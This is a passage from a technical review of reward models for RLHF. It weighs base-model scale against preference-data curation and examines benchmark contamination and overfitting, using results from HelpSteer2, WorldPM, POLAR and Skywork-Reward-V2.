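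Disagreement also limits how high any reward model can score on human votes, although the limit is usually higher than the rate at which two people agree. Suppose a share p of people prefer the more popular answer in a pair. Two random people then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², while a model that always picks the more popular answer agrees with a random person with probability p.

The labellers for InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If they disagreed to the same degree on every pair of responses, a perfect model, which always picks the response most labellers prefer, would score 84%. If they were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, it would score 73%. The ceiling for such data should lie between these figures.

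PPE has one vote per pair, so nobody can calculate its ceiling this way. Athene-RM-70B's 66.6% could be close to that ceiling or well below it. Cao and colleagues provide some evidence that judges typically have room to improve on preference data. They had 21 judges compare answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail, then fitted each attribute's weight to each dataset's labels. Average agreement on held-out pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0% without any change to the judges. Part of the shortfall therefore came from how the judges weighed qualities they could already recognise.

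A correct label can also be easy to predict from formatting. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) points out that in RewardBench's maths pairs, the right solution often puts its final result in a LaTeX box, while the wrong one puts it after the heading "# Answer". A reward model that favours boxed answers could therefore do well on these pairs without checking any maths.

### Reused prompts and leaked training data

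RM-Bench, reWordBench and M-RewardBench all draw on RewardBench's prompts, so a model that has seen those prompts in training may have an advantage on all four benchmarks. PPE's correctness questions come from tests that developers routinely run on finished language models. Of the benchmarks Malik and colleagues compared, only RewardBench 2 and PPE's human votes used mostly new prompts. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPE's data could also leak into training, but they can replace the votes with new ones at any time.

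The best-documented leak involves Skywork's first preference dataset, which has about 80,000 pairs. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), version 0.2 leaves out 4,957 pairs, roughly 6% of the data, that overlapped with RewardBench prompts. Models trained on the earlier version were therefore trained partly on the test's prompts.

The overlap doesn't explain most of Skywork's success, since the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the cleaned data still scored 93.1 on RewardBench. But developers can raise a RewardBench score even with no test prompts in the training data, if they choose that data by its effect on the score. Malik and colleagues describe the Skywork data as a selection from existing datasets, made to produce reward models that score very highly on existing benchmarks.

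### Do the scores agree?

Scores on the two RewardBenches were less closely related for other developers' models than for Ai2's own, which Ai2 saw as a possible sign of such tuning. This is weak evidence by itself, because Ai2 trained its own models with the same code on two main data sources, and their scores would be expected to move together more closely than those of a mixed group.

Comparing models with similar RewardBench 2 scores is more informative. The scores below are from Huang and colleagues.

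| Model | Base model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 95.1 | 76.5 |
| Ai2's model | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 90.2 | 76.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 93.1 | 71.8 |
| Ai2's model | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88.8 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4o (judge) | – | 86.7 | 64.9 |
| Ai2's model | Llama 3.1 8B (pretrained-only) | 84.6 | 64.9 |
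| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (judge) | – | 84.2 | 64.7 |

The two models based on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct score nearly the same on RewardBench 2, but the outside model is five points ahead on RewardBench. The pair based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct shows the same pattern, with the outside model slightly behind on RewardBench 2. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are general models that weren't built to top a reward-model leaderboard, and their scores are much closer to the pattern of Ai2's models. These results are consistent with specialist developers having tuned their reward models to RewardBench, and suggest that the tuning added about four or five points. They don't show whether the developers did this through leaked prompts or through data that suited the benchmark's categories.

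The choice of training data can raise a reward model's scores on some benchmarks but not others. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on different data from the same base model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with the same learning rate and a single pass over the data. The model trained on Skywork's data scored 87.1 on RewardBench, against about 79 for the one trained on the Tulu mixture. It also scored about six points higher on RewardBench 2, but about a point lower on RM-Bench, more than two points lower on PPE's human votes, and about the same on PPE's correctness questions. The Skywork data may have taught a real skill that the two RewardBenches emphasise, since it helped most with Focus and Safety. Still, someone who looked only at RewardBench would have thought the model was much better overall.

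Malik and colleagues, by contrast, found close agreement between five measures across 17 of their own models: the two RewardBenches, RM-Bench and the two halves of PPE. Every pair of measures had a correlation between 0.89 and 0.98, so it seems to hardly matter which benchmark a developer uses.

But three of the 17 models were deliberately made bad by training them on preference pairs with flipped labels. One of them scored 6.1 on RewardBench 2 and 21.9 on RewardBench. Any sensible benchmark would rank such models at the bottom, and a few extreme points can produce a high correlation almost regardless of how the other points are arranged.

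Without those three, the correlations among the four correctness measures fall to between 0.65 and 0.90, and their correlations with PPE's human votes fall to between 0.26 and 0.63. RewardBench has the lowest correlation with the human votes, down from 0.94 with the bad models included. With only 14 related models left, these figures are rough. They support using any of the five to catch a broken reward model and using one correctness benchmark as a fair guide to another, but not using a RewardBench score to decide which of two decent reward models better matches what people prefer.

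## The case for scale

A reward model has to understand a proof to notice that it skips a step, and an article to notice that a summary misstates it. Nearly all of that understanding comes from the base model. Pretraining covers trillions of tokens, whereas 15 million preference pairs, an unusually large number for reward training, come to about 30 billion tokens. People who expect scale to be enough infer that reward training adds little knowledge and mainly teaches the model to turn judgements it could already make into scores. They therefore expect each stronger generation of base models to yield better reward models with little extra work.

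Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) gave an early version of the argument in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They noted that larger models do better at most tasks, and saw no reason why simple alignment tasks should be an exception. They also expected that a model which struggles to recognise good outcomes would struggle to learn to produce them. If that is right, a model that has learned to write correct proofs should also be able to recognise them.

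Models not trained as reward models provide some support for scale. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers gave GPT-4 a one-line prompt to choose the better of two answers. On Meta's helpfulness test, GPT-4 agreed with the labellers 58.6% of the time, compared with 52.8% and 53.8% for two public reward models built on much smaller language models. Meta's own helpfulness model reached 63.2%, but it had the advantage of training on labels from the same collection effort. In 2025, Malik and colleagues reported that general models used as judges were among the leaders on RewardBench 2.

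*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) tests the idea more directly, with models that judge text about images. It freezes the base model and trains only a linear head of a few thousand parameters to prefer a web caption to an altered caption of the same image. With a 32-billion-parameter base model, this head beat GPT-4o by 6.6 points on VL-RewardBench. A head this small can't hold much knowledge about images, so the information that separates good answers from bad ones must already have been in the base model. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the head only matched it on two other benchmarks.

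### Early measurements, 2020 to 2023

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. At those rates, going from the smallest model to the largest (a little over six doublings) would add about 11 points, while going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000 would add 3.3. Increasing model size also looks attractive on cost, since doubling a dataset means paying for as many labels as the project has already bought.

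The figure for data doesn't apply to other datasets. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) compares four of them and finds that the benefit of more pairs depends on the dataset. Extra pairs sometimes lowered RewardBench scores, and in one comparison 10,000 pairs from one dataset beat 140,000 from another.

Askell and colleagues compared preference training with imitation, in which a model trains only on the better example of each pair. They tested models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Preference training did much better on graded tasks, such as summarization, where quality comes in degrees, and its lead often grew with model size. The two methods were about equal on pass-or-fail tasks, such as writing code that has tests. This suggests that preference training benefits from larger models, at least on graded tasks.

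They also tried training the models on millions of pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia edits before the final reward training. When only 500 pairs were available for the final task, this extra stage clearly helped models above about 1 billion parameters but not smaller ones.

A few months later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained reward models in the same range of sizes on conversations with crowdworkers. For helpfulness they fitted

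accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the parameters adds about half a point and doubling the data about one point. Data therefore counts for roughly twice as much as size, whereas Stiennon and colleagues had found size more valuable. When Bai and colleagues trained on the summary comparisons from the 2020 work, they found a fairly sharp change between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion, and no simple formula fitted. The exchange rate between size and data seems to depend heavily on the task.

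Their largest reward model also agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it was trained on crowdworkers' choices. The base model's knowledge could explain this, but so could averaging, since a model fitted to thousands of choices smooths out individual workers' mistakes. The test was also small, with only about 320 examples.

For Llama 2, Meta trained reward models of several sizes on a set of labels that grew each week. Larger models were more accurate when trained on a similar amount of data. Accuracy also had not levelled off as the data grew, which Meta took as a sign that more annotation would help. The result therefore supports collecting more data as much as it supports using larger models.

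The best argument for prioritizing model size comes from mathematics. *AceMath* (2024) reports learning curves for reward models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. On school-level problems, models of every size improved as training went on. On tests that require college-level knowledge, more data barely helped the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, while the 14 and 32 billion parameter models kept improving. A model that can't follow a solution probably won't learn to grade it from more examples of graded solutions.

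### Fifteen million forum votes

A broader form of the view is that reward training matters and should be scaled along with the model. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this in *WorldPM* with about 15 million preference pairs from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. In each pair, the chosen answer has more net votes than the rejected one. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on these pairs, using each pair once, and tracked the loss on parts of existing benchmarks.

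| Kind of test | What the reward model has to do | Loss as training data grew |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Reject a planted error or a polished but off-topic answer | Fell at every model size |
| Objective | Pick the correct answer in maths, code, knowledge or instruction following | 72B: fell throughout. 7B: fell slightly on two tests, rose on some harder ones. 1.5B: no improvement |
| Subjective | Match the choice of a voter, a trained annotator or GPT-4 | Soon levelled off or rose at every size, with 7B and 72B about equal |

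The objective tests fit the case for scale well, but the subjective tests do not. On the objective tests, the same training data helped the largest model and barely helped the smallest.

Wang and colleagues suspect that style is part of the reason. Early in training, a model got 82% of forum pairs right when voters had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. Accuracy then rose steadily on the second group and held steady on the first, so the model was relying less on length. If Chatbot Arena voters and GPT-4 still favour long answers, a model that stops favouring them will score lower on their labels. After a statistical correction for length and formatting, the 72B model did beat the 7B model, except on GPT-4's labels.

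But more forum data still brought no improvement after the correction. Style also can't explain the result on HelpSteer2, where trained annotators labelled the data under strict quality control and the correction changed little. Wang and colleagues conclude that progress on subjective questions depends less on scaling this kind of training than on improving annotation and preference modelling.

The forum training was also a useful starting point for ordinary reward training. When both models were further trained on 7,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, the forum stage raised the 72B model's score on PPE's maths pairs from 69.9% to 77.2%, but the 7B model's only from 71.0% to 71.6%. The broader view depends on reward training helping larger models more, as it did here.

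However, the forum stage, which used fifteen million votes, helped less when the model was also trained on a large set of good preference pairs closer to the task. With 800,000 further pairs instead of 7,000, the forum stage raised the 72B model's maths score only from 79.4% to 83.0%. The 72B model trained on the 800,000 pairs without the forum stage also beat the one trained with the forum stage and 7,000 pairs on all six parts of PPE, including human votes.

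### Learning to tell language models apart

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, found a training signal that needs no votes. Their method, POLAR, draws two answers to a prompt from one language model, A, and one answer from another, B. The reward model sees the prompt and A's first answer, which serves as a reference, and scores how well each of the other two matches it. The loss is

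loss = −log σ(r(A₁, A₂) − r(A₁, B₁))

so training pushes the score of A's second answer above the score of B's. The label costs nothing because the developer knows which model wrote what. With a large pool of models, the supply of such comparisons is practically unlimited.

This stage gives the reward model no information about which answer is better. Dou and colleagues justify this approach with the result behind DPO, which uses the log-ratio between two policies' probabilities as the reward. They see a reward model as fundamentally a measure of the difference between two policies, so if A behaves as the developer wants, measuring how closely a policy resembles A is the same as measuring how good it is.

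A second, much smaller stage uses human preferences. Annotators rank three answers to a prompt, the best becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst. The finished model still needs a reference answer for every prompt.

To see how the first stage scales, Dou and colleagues trained five models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters and fitted the validation loss as

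L = 0.9 × N^−0.0425

where N is the number of parameters. Ten times the parameters multiplies the loss by 10^−0.0425, or about 0.907, a reduction of about 9%. Doubling the parameters lowers it by about 3%, and halving it would take about 12 million times as many parameters. The fit is close (R² = 0.99), but the gains it describes are slow. At 1 billion parameters the formula gives a loss of 0.37, compared with 0.69 for a model that scores both answers equally.

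The formula, extrapolated beyond the fitted range, predicts about 6% less loss at 7 billion parameters than at 1.8 billion. The full POLAR models have these two sizes, and they predicted human preferences with about equal accuracy.

### Why lower loss need not mean higher accuracy

Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, while the loss also depends on the gap between the two scores. Suppose a reward model already ranks a pair correctly and widens the gap from 1 to 2. The loss on that pair falls from 0.31 to 0.13, but accuracy stays the same. If the model instead moves the gap on a wrongly ranked pair from −0.1 to +0.1, the loss falls only from 0.74 to 0.64, but the pair is now ranked correctly. The same fall in average loss can therefore bring a large gain in accuracy or none, depending on which pairs it comes from.

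A model's loss can rise while its accuracy holds steady if it grows more confident in a few wrong rankings. The rising losses on WorldPM's subjective tests therefore don't prove that the model ranked more pairs wrongly.

POLAR's fitted loss also measures performance on a different task, recognising when answers come from the same language model. A network can get better at this by learning habits of phrasing that people don't care about.

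Near-ties are another limit. Meta's helpfulness model agreed with labellers on 80.7% of pairs where they rated one answer significantly better, but on only 54.7% of pairs where they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. If the labels on those closer pairs are nearly random, a larger model has little left to learn from them.

The difference between POLAR's two sizes appeared in reinforcement learning. A Llama 3.1 8B policy averaged 47.4 over 20 benchmarks before training, 52.7 after training with the 1.8B reward model, and 56.3 after training with the 7B one. For two of the other three policies, the 7B model's lead was only about half a point. In at least one case, POLAR's first stage mattered more than size. An InternLM3 8B policy scored 62.6 with the 1.8B reward model that had gone through that stage and 60.8 with a 7B one that had not.

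Dou and colleagues also report large leads for POLAR over conventional reward models, such as 81.0% against 54.8% on science and technology questions. However, for each prompt, POLAR received a top-ranked answer as a reference. They also tried giving this answer to the other models, but those models had not been trained to use it.

### Reward training on unlabelled web text

In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) built comparisons from mathematical web text, without votes or model-written answers. They split each passage in two and treated the first part as a prompt. The true continuation is the chosen answer, and the continuations of the other passages in the batch are the rejected ones, so a batch of 32 passages gives 31 comparisons for each prompt.

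After 11 million tokens of this training, a reward model built on Llama 3.2 3B scored up to 7.7 points higher on RewardBench 2 than the same network with an untrained head, with gains of 16.1 points in Math and 5.4 in Safety. These are the highest gains at any point in training, so they somewhat overstate the improvement. The gain depended on hard comparisons. When Fan and colleagues cut the text only at sentence boundaries, which left mostly unrelated passages in each batch, the overall gain shrank to 0.8 points.

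The same recipe produced better reward models when the base model was stronger. Reward models built on Llama 3.2 scored 33.2 on RewardBench 2 with 1 billion parameters and 36.2 with 3 billion. Those built on Qwen 2.5 Instruct scored 46.2 with 3 billion and 57.0 with 7 billion. Since no one labelled any answers, the differences must come from the base models, although the Qwen models had been through post-training and the Llama models had not. Even the best score is about 16 points below what Ai2 got by training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on ordinary preference pairs.

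Fan and colleagues then used the Qwen 7B reward model, which was trained without labels, to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy on MATH, a set of competition problems. The policy's accuracy rose from 26.8% to 42.0%, about the same as the 41.9% it reached with the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2. But the same Qwen network with a random head raised accuracy to 39.9%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the reward training. An 8-billion-parameter policy reached 43.7% with the web-text model, and 44.7% and 46.5% with the two Skywork models.

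### What the view predicts

If scaling base models is enough, later evidence should bear out several expectations:

- With the same preference pairs and recipe, a larger or newer base model should give a more accurate reward model. The gain should be largest where judging takes knowledge or calculation, as in AceMath's harder tests.
- The advantage of carefully chosen preference data should shrink as base models improve. If small models with excellent data keep beating much larger ones with ordinary data, scale is not enough.
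- General models with only a judging prompt should catch up with specially trained reward models, and stay level as both move to newer base models.
- Larger reward models should train better policies as well as score higher on benchmarks. *RewardDance* (2025) reports this for image and video generation, with reward models of 1 to 26 billion parameters.

The broader form also predicts that large-scale reward training will help more as models grow. WorldPM supports this for maths and code but not for subjective preferences, where it found no clear trend even with 15 million pairs and 72 billion parameters. If the labels are the reason, larger models should outperform smaller ones once several careful annotators have judged each pair.

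## The case for better preference data and training recipes

A base model can tell two answers apart by features such as correctness, tone, length or formatting. Preference labels determine which of these differences raise the score. The argument for prioritizing data is that a larger base model is of limited use if the labels reward the wrong differences, because it will learn those differences more exactly.

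In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA came close to testing this. They trained Llama 3 70B on each of four public datasets, and a larger base model, Nemotron-4 340B, on the best of the four, their own HelpSteer2. The scores below are averages over RewardBench's four core sections. The score for Pythia 1.4B, a much smaller model that another team trained, comes from the public leaderboard.

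| Base model | Preference data | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B | HelpSteer2 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | HelpSteer2 | 88.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | Open Assistant | 79.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | HH-RLHF | 73.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Open Assistant | 70.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | HelpSteer | 66.1 |

Changing the dataset moved the 70B model's score by almost 23 points, while using the 340B model instead added only 3. With the worst dataset, the 70B model scored below a model one-fiftieth its size. The gap between datasets may be smaller than these scores suggest, because Wang and colleagues chose the learning rate for HelpSteer2 and reused it for the other datasets.

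### Building a scalar reward model step by step

*HelpSteer2-Preference* found in early trials that Llama 3.1 70B Instruct was a better starting point for a reward model than either its pretrained-only version or Nemotron-4 340B, which is almost five times as large. Both results fit the pattern that good post-training helps a reward model, and the second suggests that post-training can matter more than size.

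The prompts should resemble the requests the reward model will later see. Wang and colleagues took over 95% of theirs from ShareGPT, a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations. They sorted the prompts into about 1,000 topics and sampled evenly from them so that popular topics wouldn't dominate, and they gave the most complex requests double weight. They removed prompts with code or in languages other than English because their annotators couldn't judge the answers.

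The answers should be varied too. One 43-billion-parameter model wrote every answer in the original HelpSteer dataset, so a reward model trained on that data was exposed only to that model's mistakes. In HelpSteer2, the two answers to each prompt always came from different sources. The sources included NVIDIA models with 8 to 340 billion parameters, an outside model and human writers. Answer length was also less correlated with helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2 (0.08, down from 0.20), which makes a reward model less likely to learn to favour long answers.

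Labels are the expensive part of building a preference dataset. HelpSteer had one annotator rate each answer, while HelpSteer2 had at least three, plus two more when the first three disagreed strongly. Agreement on helpfulness in HelpSteer2 started at 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.71 after the team clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable annotators and kept only the three closest ratings for each answer, and to 0.79 after the team dropped answers that annotators still disagreed on. Part of this rise comes from keeping the closest ratings, which raises measured agreement even if nobody judges more carefully. The team and its vendor discarded about half of all the annotations, leaving 10,681 prompts.

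Filtering removes pairs whose label is probably wrong or too close to call. HelpSteer2's annotators also compared the two answers to each prompt directly. *HelpSteer2-Preference* dropped the 10% of these comparisons on which annotators disagreed most, along with those whose average preference rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

The choice of loss matters less than one might expect. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained the same model on the same pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss and seven alternatives. Bradley–Terry scored highest on RewardBench at 93.8, and four others came within half a point. The lowest score, 87.6, came from a loss that judges each answer separately as good or bad. Such a loss suits pairs poorly because the rejected answer to an easy prompt may be better than the chosen answer to a hard one.

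A loss can do better if it uses information that a plain pair leaves out. The annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* also recorded whether the better answer was slightly better (m = 1), better (2) or much better (3). Multiplying the loss on each pair by this strength,

loss = −m log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

raised the RewardBench score from 91.5 to 92.7. Another version, which pushed the two scores at least m apart, brought no gain.

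Finally, the developer sets the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, and the number of epochs, or passes over the data. Larger models usually need smaller steps. Wang and colleagues tried five learning rates for each model and settled on 0.000002 for the 70B model and 0.0000007 for the 340B one. They made two passes and kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out data. The first Skywork models were also trained for two passes. Malik and colleagues found that more than one pass can help, although the usual advice is to stop after one because a model can start memorising pairs it has already seen.

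### Ratings on several attributes

HelpSteer2's annotators rated each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity before choosing between two answers. A reward model for these ratings has a head with five outputs, one for each attribute, and training minimises the squared difference between each output and the human rating. This method is called multi-attribute regression, and it is the main alternative to training on pairs.

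The developer combines the outputs into a single score with a weighted sum. For the Llama 3 70B model, Wang and colleagues used 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. If two answers both get 3 for helpfulness and 4 for coherence, but one gets 4 for correctness and the other gets 2, their scores are 6.95 and 5.35. The team picked these weights because they best separated chosen from rejected answers on RewardBench's prompts, which may make the model look slightly better on that benchmark.

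Regression has two advantages over the Bradley–Terry loss. A rating of 4 means the same on every prompt, so a developer can filter data with a fixed threshold. And because verbosity has its own output, the model is less likely to treat length as a sign of helpfulness. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) gives the second advantage as a reason for using regression in Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which scored 92.0 on RewardBench's core sections, the highest score in June 2024.

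ArmoRM came close to that score with 8 billion parameters. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, started from an existing Bradley–Terry reward model built on Llama 3 8B and froze its weights. They added a linear layer that predicts 19 ratings, learned from eight datasets. Fixed weights would be too rigid for so many attributes, because safety matters a lot for a dangerous request and very little for algebra. So a small second network reads the prompt x and sets the weights g(x):

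score = Σ gᵢ(x) × (rᵢ − λᵢ × r_verbosity)

Most of the 19 ratings rose with verbosity, so each rating i was given a penalty λᵢ just large enough to remove that correlation on a reference dataset. The second network was then trained on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. One graphics card was enough for this training because the large network stayed frozen.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 with Prior Sets included, compared with 83.6 for the frozen 8B model it was built on and 89.3 for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. The 8B model apparently already contained the information needed for the extra 5.4 points but had learned to use it poorly.

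But the improvement did not carry over to other tests. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared many open reward models on seven benchmarks. ArmoRM averaged 67.4, and the model it was built on averaged 67.5. ArmoRM was better on both versions of RewardBench and slightly worse on the other five benchmarks.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* provides the fairest comparison of ratings and pairs because its annotators gave both for the same answers. The best model trained on ratings scored 93.0 and the best trained on pairs scored 92.7, so neither format has a clear advantage. Training on ratings and then on pairs raised the score to 93.7. Pairs seem to capture preferences that ratings miss, since annotators still consistently preferred one answer in almost half of the cases where both had the same helpfulness rating.

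### Skywork-Reward and its 80,000 pairs

The first Skywork-Reward models appeared a few months after Nemotron-4-340B-Reward and beat it with far fewer parameters. Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI collected no new labels. They combined seven public datasets, which held about 378,000 preference pairs in total, and kept about 80,000 of the pairs.

About 93% of the original pairs came from the Magpie datasets, in which Llama models generated the prompts and answers, and ArmoRM's scores determined which answer was "chosen". The team kept the 30% of maths and coding pairs with the highest average scores, and the top 10% of the rest. ArmoRM tended to rate answers from an 8B model above those from 70B models, so the team subtracted a little from the 8B model's scores to favour the stronger models.

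Adding every adversarial safety pair hurt general accuracy more than it helped safety. The team therefore kept only the pairs that an earlier version of the reward model already ranked correctly, which improved safety with almost no loss of general accuracy. The final mixture also included HelpSteer2 and OffsetBias, a set of pairs whose rejected answers look polished but contain specific errors.

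To measure the effect of the data, the team trained the same two models on three datasets. The scores are for RewardBench's four core sections.

| Preference data | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Gemma 2 27B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier public mixture, 700,000 pairs | 86.9 | 88.1 |
| Skywork's sources before filtering, 378,000 pairs | 91.8 | 92.6 |
| Skywork's final selection, 80,000 pairs | 92.5 | 93.8 |

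Switching from the first dataset to the last added more than 5 points to each model's score, while increasing model size from 8 to 27 billion parameters added about 1. Most of the gain came from using different sources. Filtering added only 0.7 points for the smaller model and 1.2 for the larger, though it also cut the data by almost four-fifths. The smaller model's score on Chat Hard rose from 67.3 to 87.3, probably in part because OffsetBias trains a skill similar to the one Chat Hard tests.

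These gains are partly specific to RewardBench, though the overlap in prompts explains little of them. The *HelpSteer2-Preference* team compared Skywork's 27B model with its own 70B model on the parts of Chat Hard. The two scored within about 2 points of each other on the parts labelled by people, but the Skywork model led by 11 to 19 points on those labelled by GPT-4. The team suspected this was because OffsetBias contains GPT-4's judgements.

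With further filtering and more Magpie pairs, Liu and colleagues raised the two models' scores to 95.5 and 96.8. They withheld these versions, partly because they couldn't tell whether the reward models had improved or had only fitted the benchmark better.

### How Skywork-Reward-V2 chose its pairs

By 2025, a high RewardBench score did little to predict a model's results elsewhere. Liu and colleagues found that as open models' RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, their scores on newer benchmarks didn't consistently improve. Of the top 20 models, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data. The team therefore concentrated on data for the second generation of its reward models. It gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. Language models had written the prompts or answers in almost all of them. The team then corrected or removed bad labels in two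 stages.

The first stage handled up to about a million pairs, in eight rounds. Each round went roughly as follows:

1. Language models describe each pair: the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what the user wants, and how to judge the answers.
2. People label some of the pairs using these descriptions. They may use search engines, run code and consult language models, but must make the final decision themselves. These are the "gold" pairs.
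3. The team trains a reward model on pairs that language models have labelled (the "silver" pairs) and tests it on the gold ones.
4. For each gold pair, the system looks for similar unlabelled pairs. If the reward model ranked the gold pair wrongly, it retrieves eight. Otherwise it retrieves 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct choice. With p at 0.6 that means four pairs, and with p at 0.9 only one.
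5. A group of language models labels the retrieved pairs. Each judge sees similar gold pairs as examples and votes several times, and the system then combines the votes across judges.

People therefore focus on finding the reward model's mistakes and showing the judges how to correct them. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or about 100,000 in total. At the paper's estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, this cost about $10,000 to $70,000, not counting unpaid labelling by some of the researchers.

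In the second stage, models processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human involvement. The team trained another reward model, the "gold" model, using only the pairs that people had verified. They kept a pair if its original label agreed with the gold model and with either the best reward model from the first stage or the language-model judges. They kept about 26 million pairs.

The team asked people to judge a random sample to check the filter. These judges agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of those it reversed. With the first-generation 8B Skywork model as the filter, these figures would have been 69% and 57%.

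All eight models used the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and started from instruction-tuned Llama models or Qwen3 models. The one unusual training choice was to process 10,240 pairs per step instead of 256, which reduced computation by about 35% without changing accuracy.

### Results by size

The table shows Skywork-Reward-V2's scores on seven benchmarks, with two earlier models at the bottom for comparison. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B had the highest average of any earlier open reward model.

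| Base model | Average | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PPE correctness | PPE votes | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 70.9 | 85.2 | 61.3 | 74.4 | 67.6 | 68.3 | 65.3 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 75.2 | 90.3 | 68.3 | 78.7 | 72.9 | 70.5 | 67.6 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 77.8 | 93.4 | 75.5 | 81.6 | 69.5 | 74.7 | 69.5 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.3 | 93.7 | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 75.1 | 70.6 | 81.2 |
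| Llama 3.2 1B | 72.3 | 89.9 | 64.3 | 76.3 | 65.0 | 67.4 | 66.6 | 76.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.1 | 93.0 | 74.7 | 81.1 | 69.2 | 72.1 | 69.1 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.8 | 96.4 | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 | 83.4 | 77.3 | 86.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with reversed pairs | 88.6 | 97.8 | 86.5 | 96.0 | 83.4 | 87.2 | 79.8 | 89.3 |
| First-generation Skywork 8B (v0.2) | 69.1 | 93.1 | 71.8 | 64.7 | 62.9 | 62.5 | 62.2 | 66.6 |
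| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 73.8 | 95.1 | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 | 64.4 | 64.2 | 70.5 |

The best evidence that data matters is the comparison between the two generations of the 8B model. Both use Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the same loss, but the average score rose from 69.1 to 85.8. The score on RewardBench rose just 3.3 points, because the older model was already near the top.

The 1.7B model had a higher average score than INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which has about 40 times as many parameters. It scored higher on five of the seven benchmarks but was 8 points behind on RewardBench 2 and 5 points behind on RewardBench.

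The benchmark averages may somewhat overstate how good the small models are. The 1.7B model scored 75.2 on the seven benchmarks against GPT-4o's 70.4, but on the team's own held-out set of human judgements it agreed with people 71.0% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. The 8B Llama model reached 81.2% on the same set, so it kept its lead over GPT-4o.

The 8B model's 77.3% on PPE's human votes suggests that the highest achievable score is at least 10 points above Athene-RM-70B's 66.6%, unless some test votes leaked into training. The team removed every pair that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt, which makes a large leak less likely.

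### Which parts of the curation helped

Adding more preference pairs helped very little on its own. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on each of about 40 existing preference datasets. The best model averaged 69.4 on the seven benchmarks, while one trained on all the datasets combined averaged 68.9. Some datasets mainly improved scores on one kind of test. For instance, training on 100,000 votes from Chatbot Arena gave the highest score on PPE's votes, which come from the same website, but only 52.2 on RewardBench 2.

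The team also tracked an early 16-million-pair version of its own data through the eight rounds:

| Pairs used for training | Average after round 1 | Average after round 8 |
|---|---|---|
| As collected | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by the judges and reward model, without human guidance | 71.5 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 74.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 77.0 | 83.0 |

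Human guidance accounts for most of the difference. In a separate single-round test, filtering with language models alone added 0.1 points, while human filtering added 2.3. Showing the language-model judges similar gold pairs raised the score by 0.9 points compared with judging without them.

Human labels also helped more when annotators had more information and tools. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had written descriptions of each pair, and to 3.2 when they could also use search engines and language models. This is a reason for caution about human labels in general, since many older datasets came from annotators without such help.

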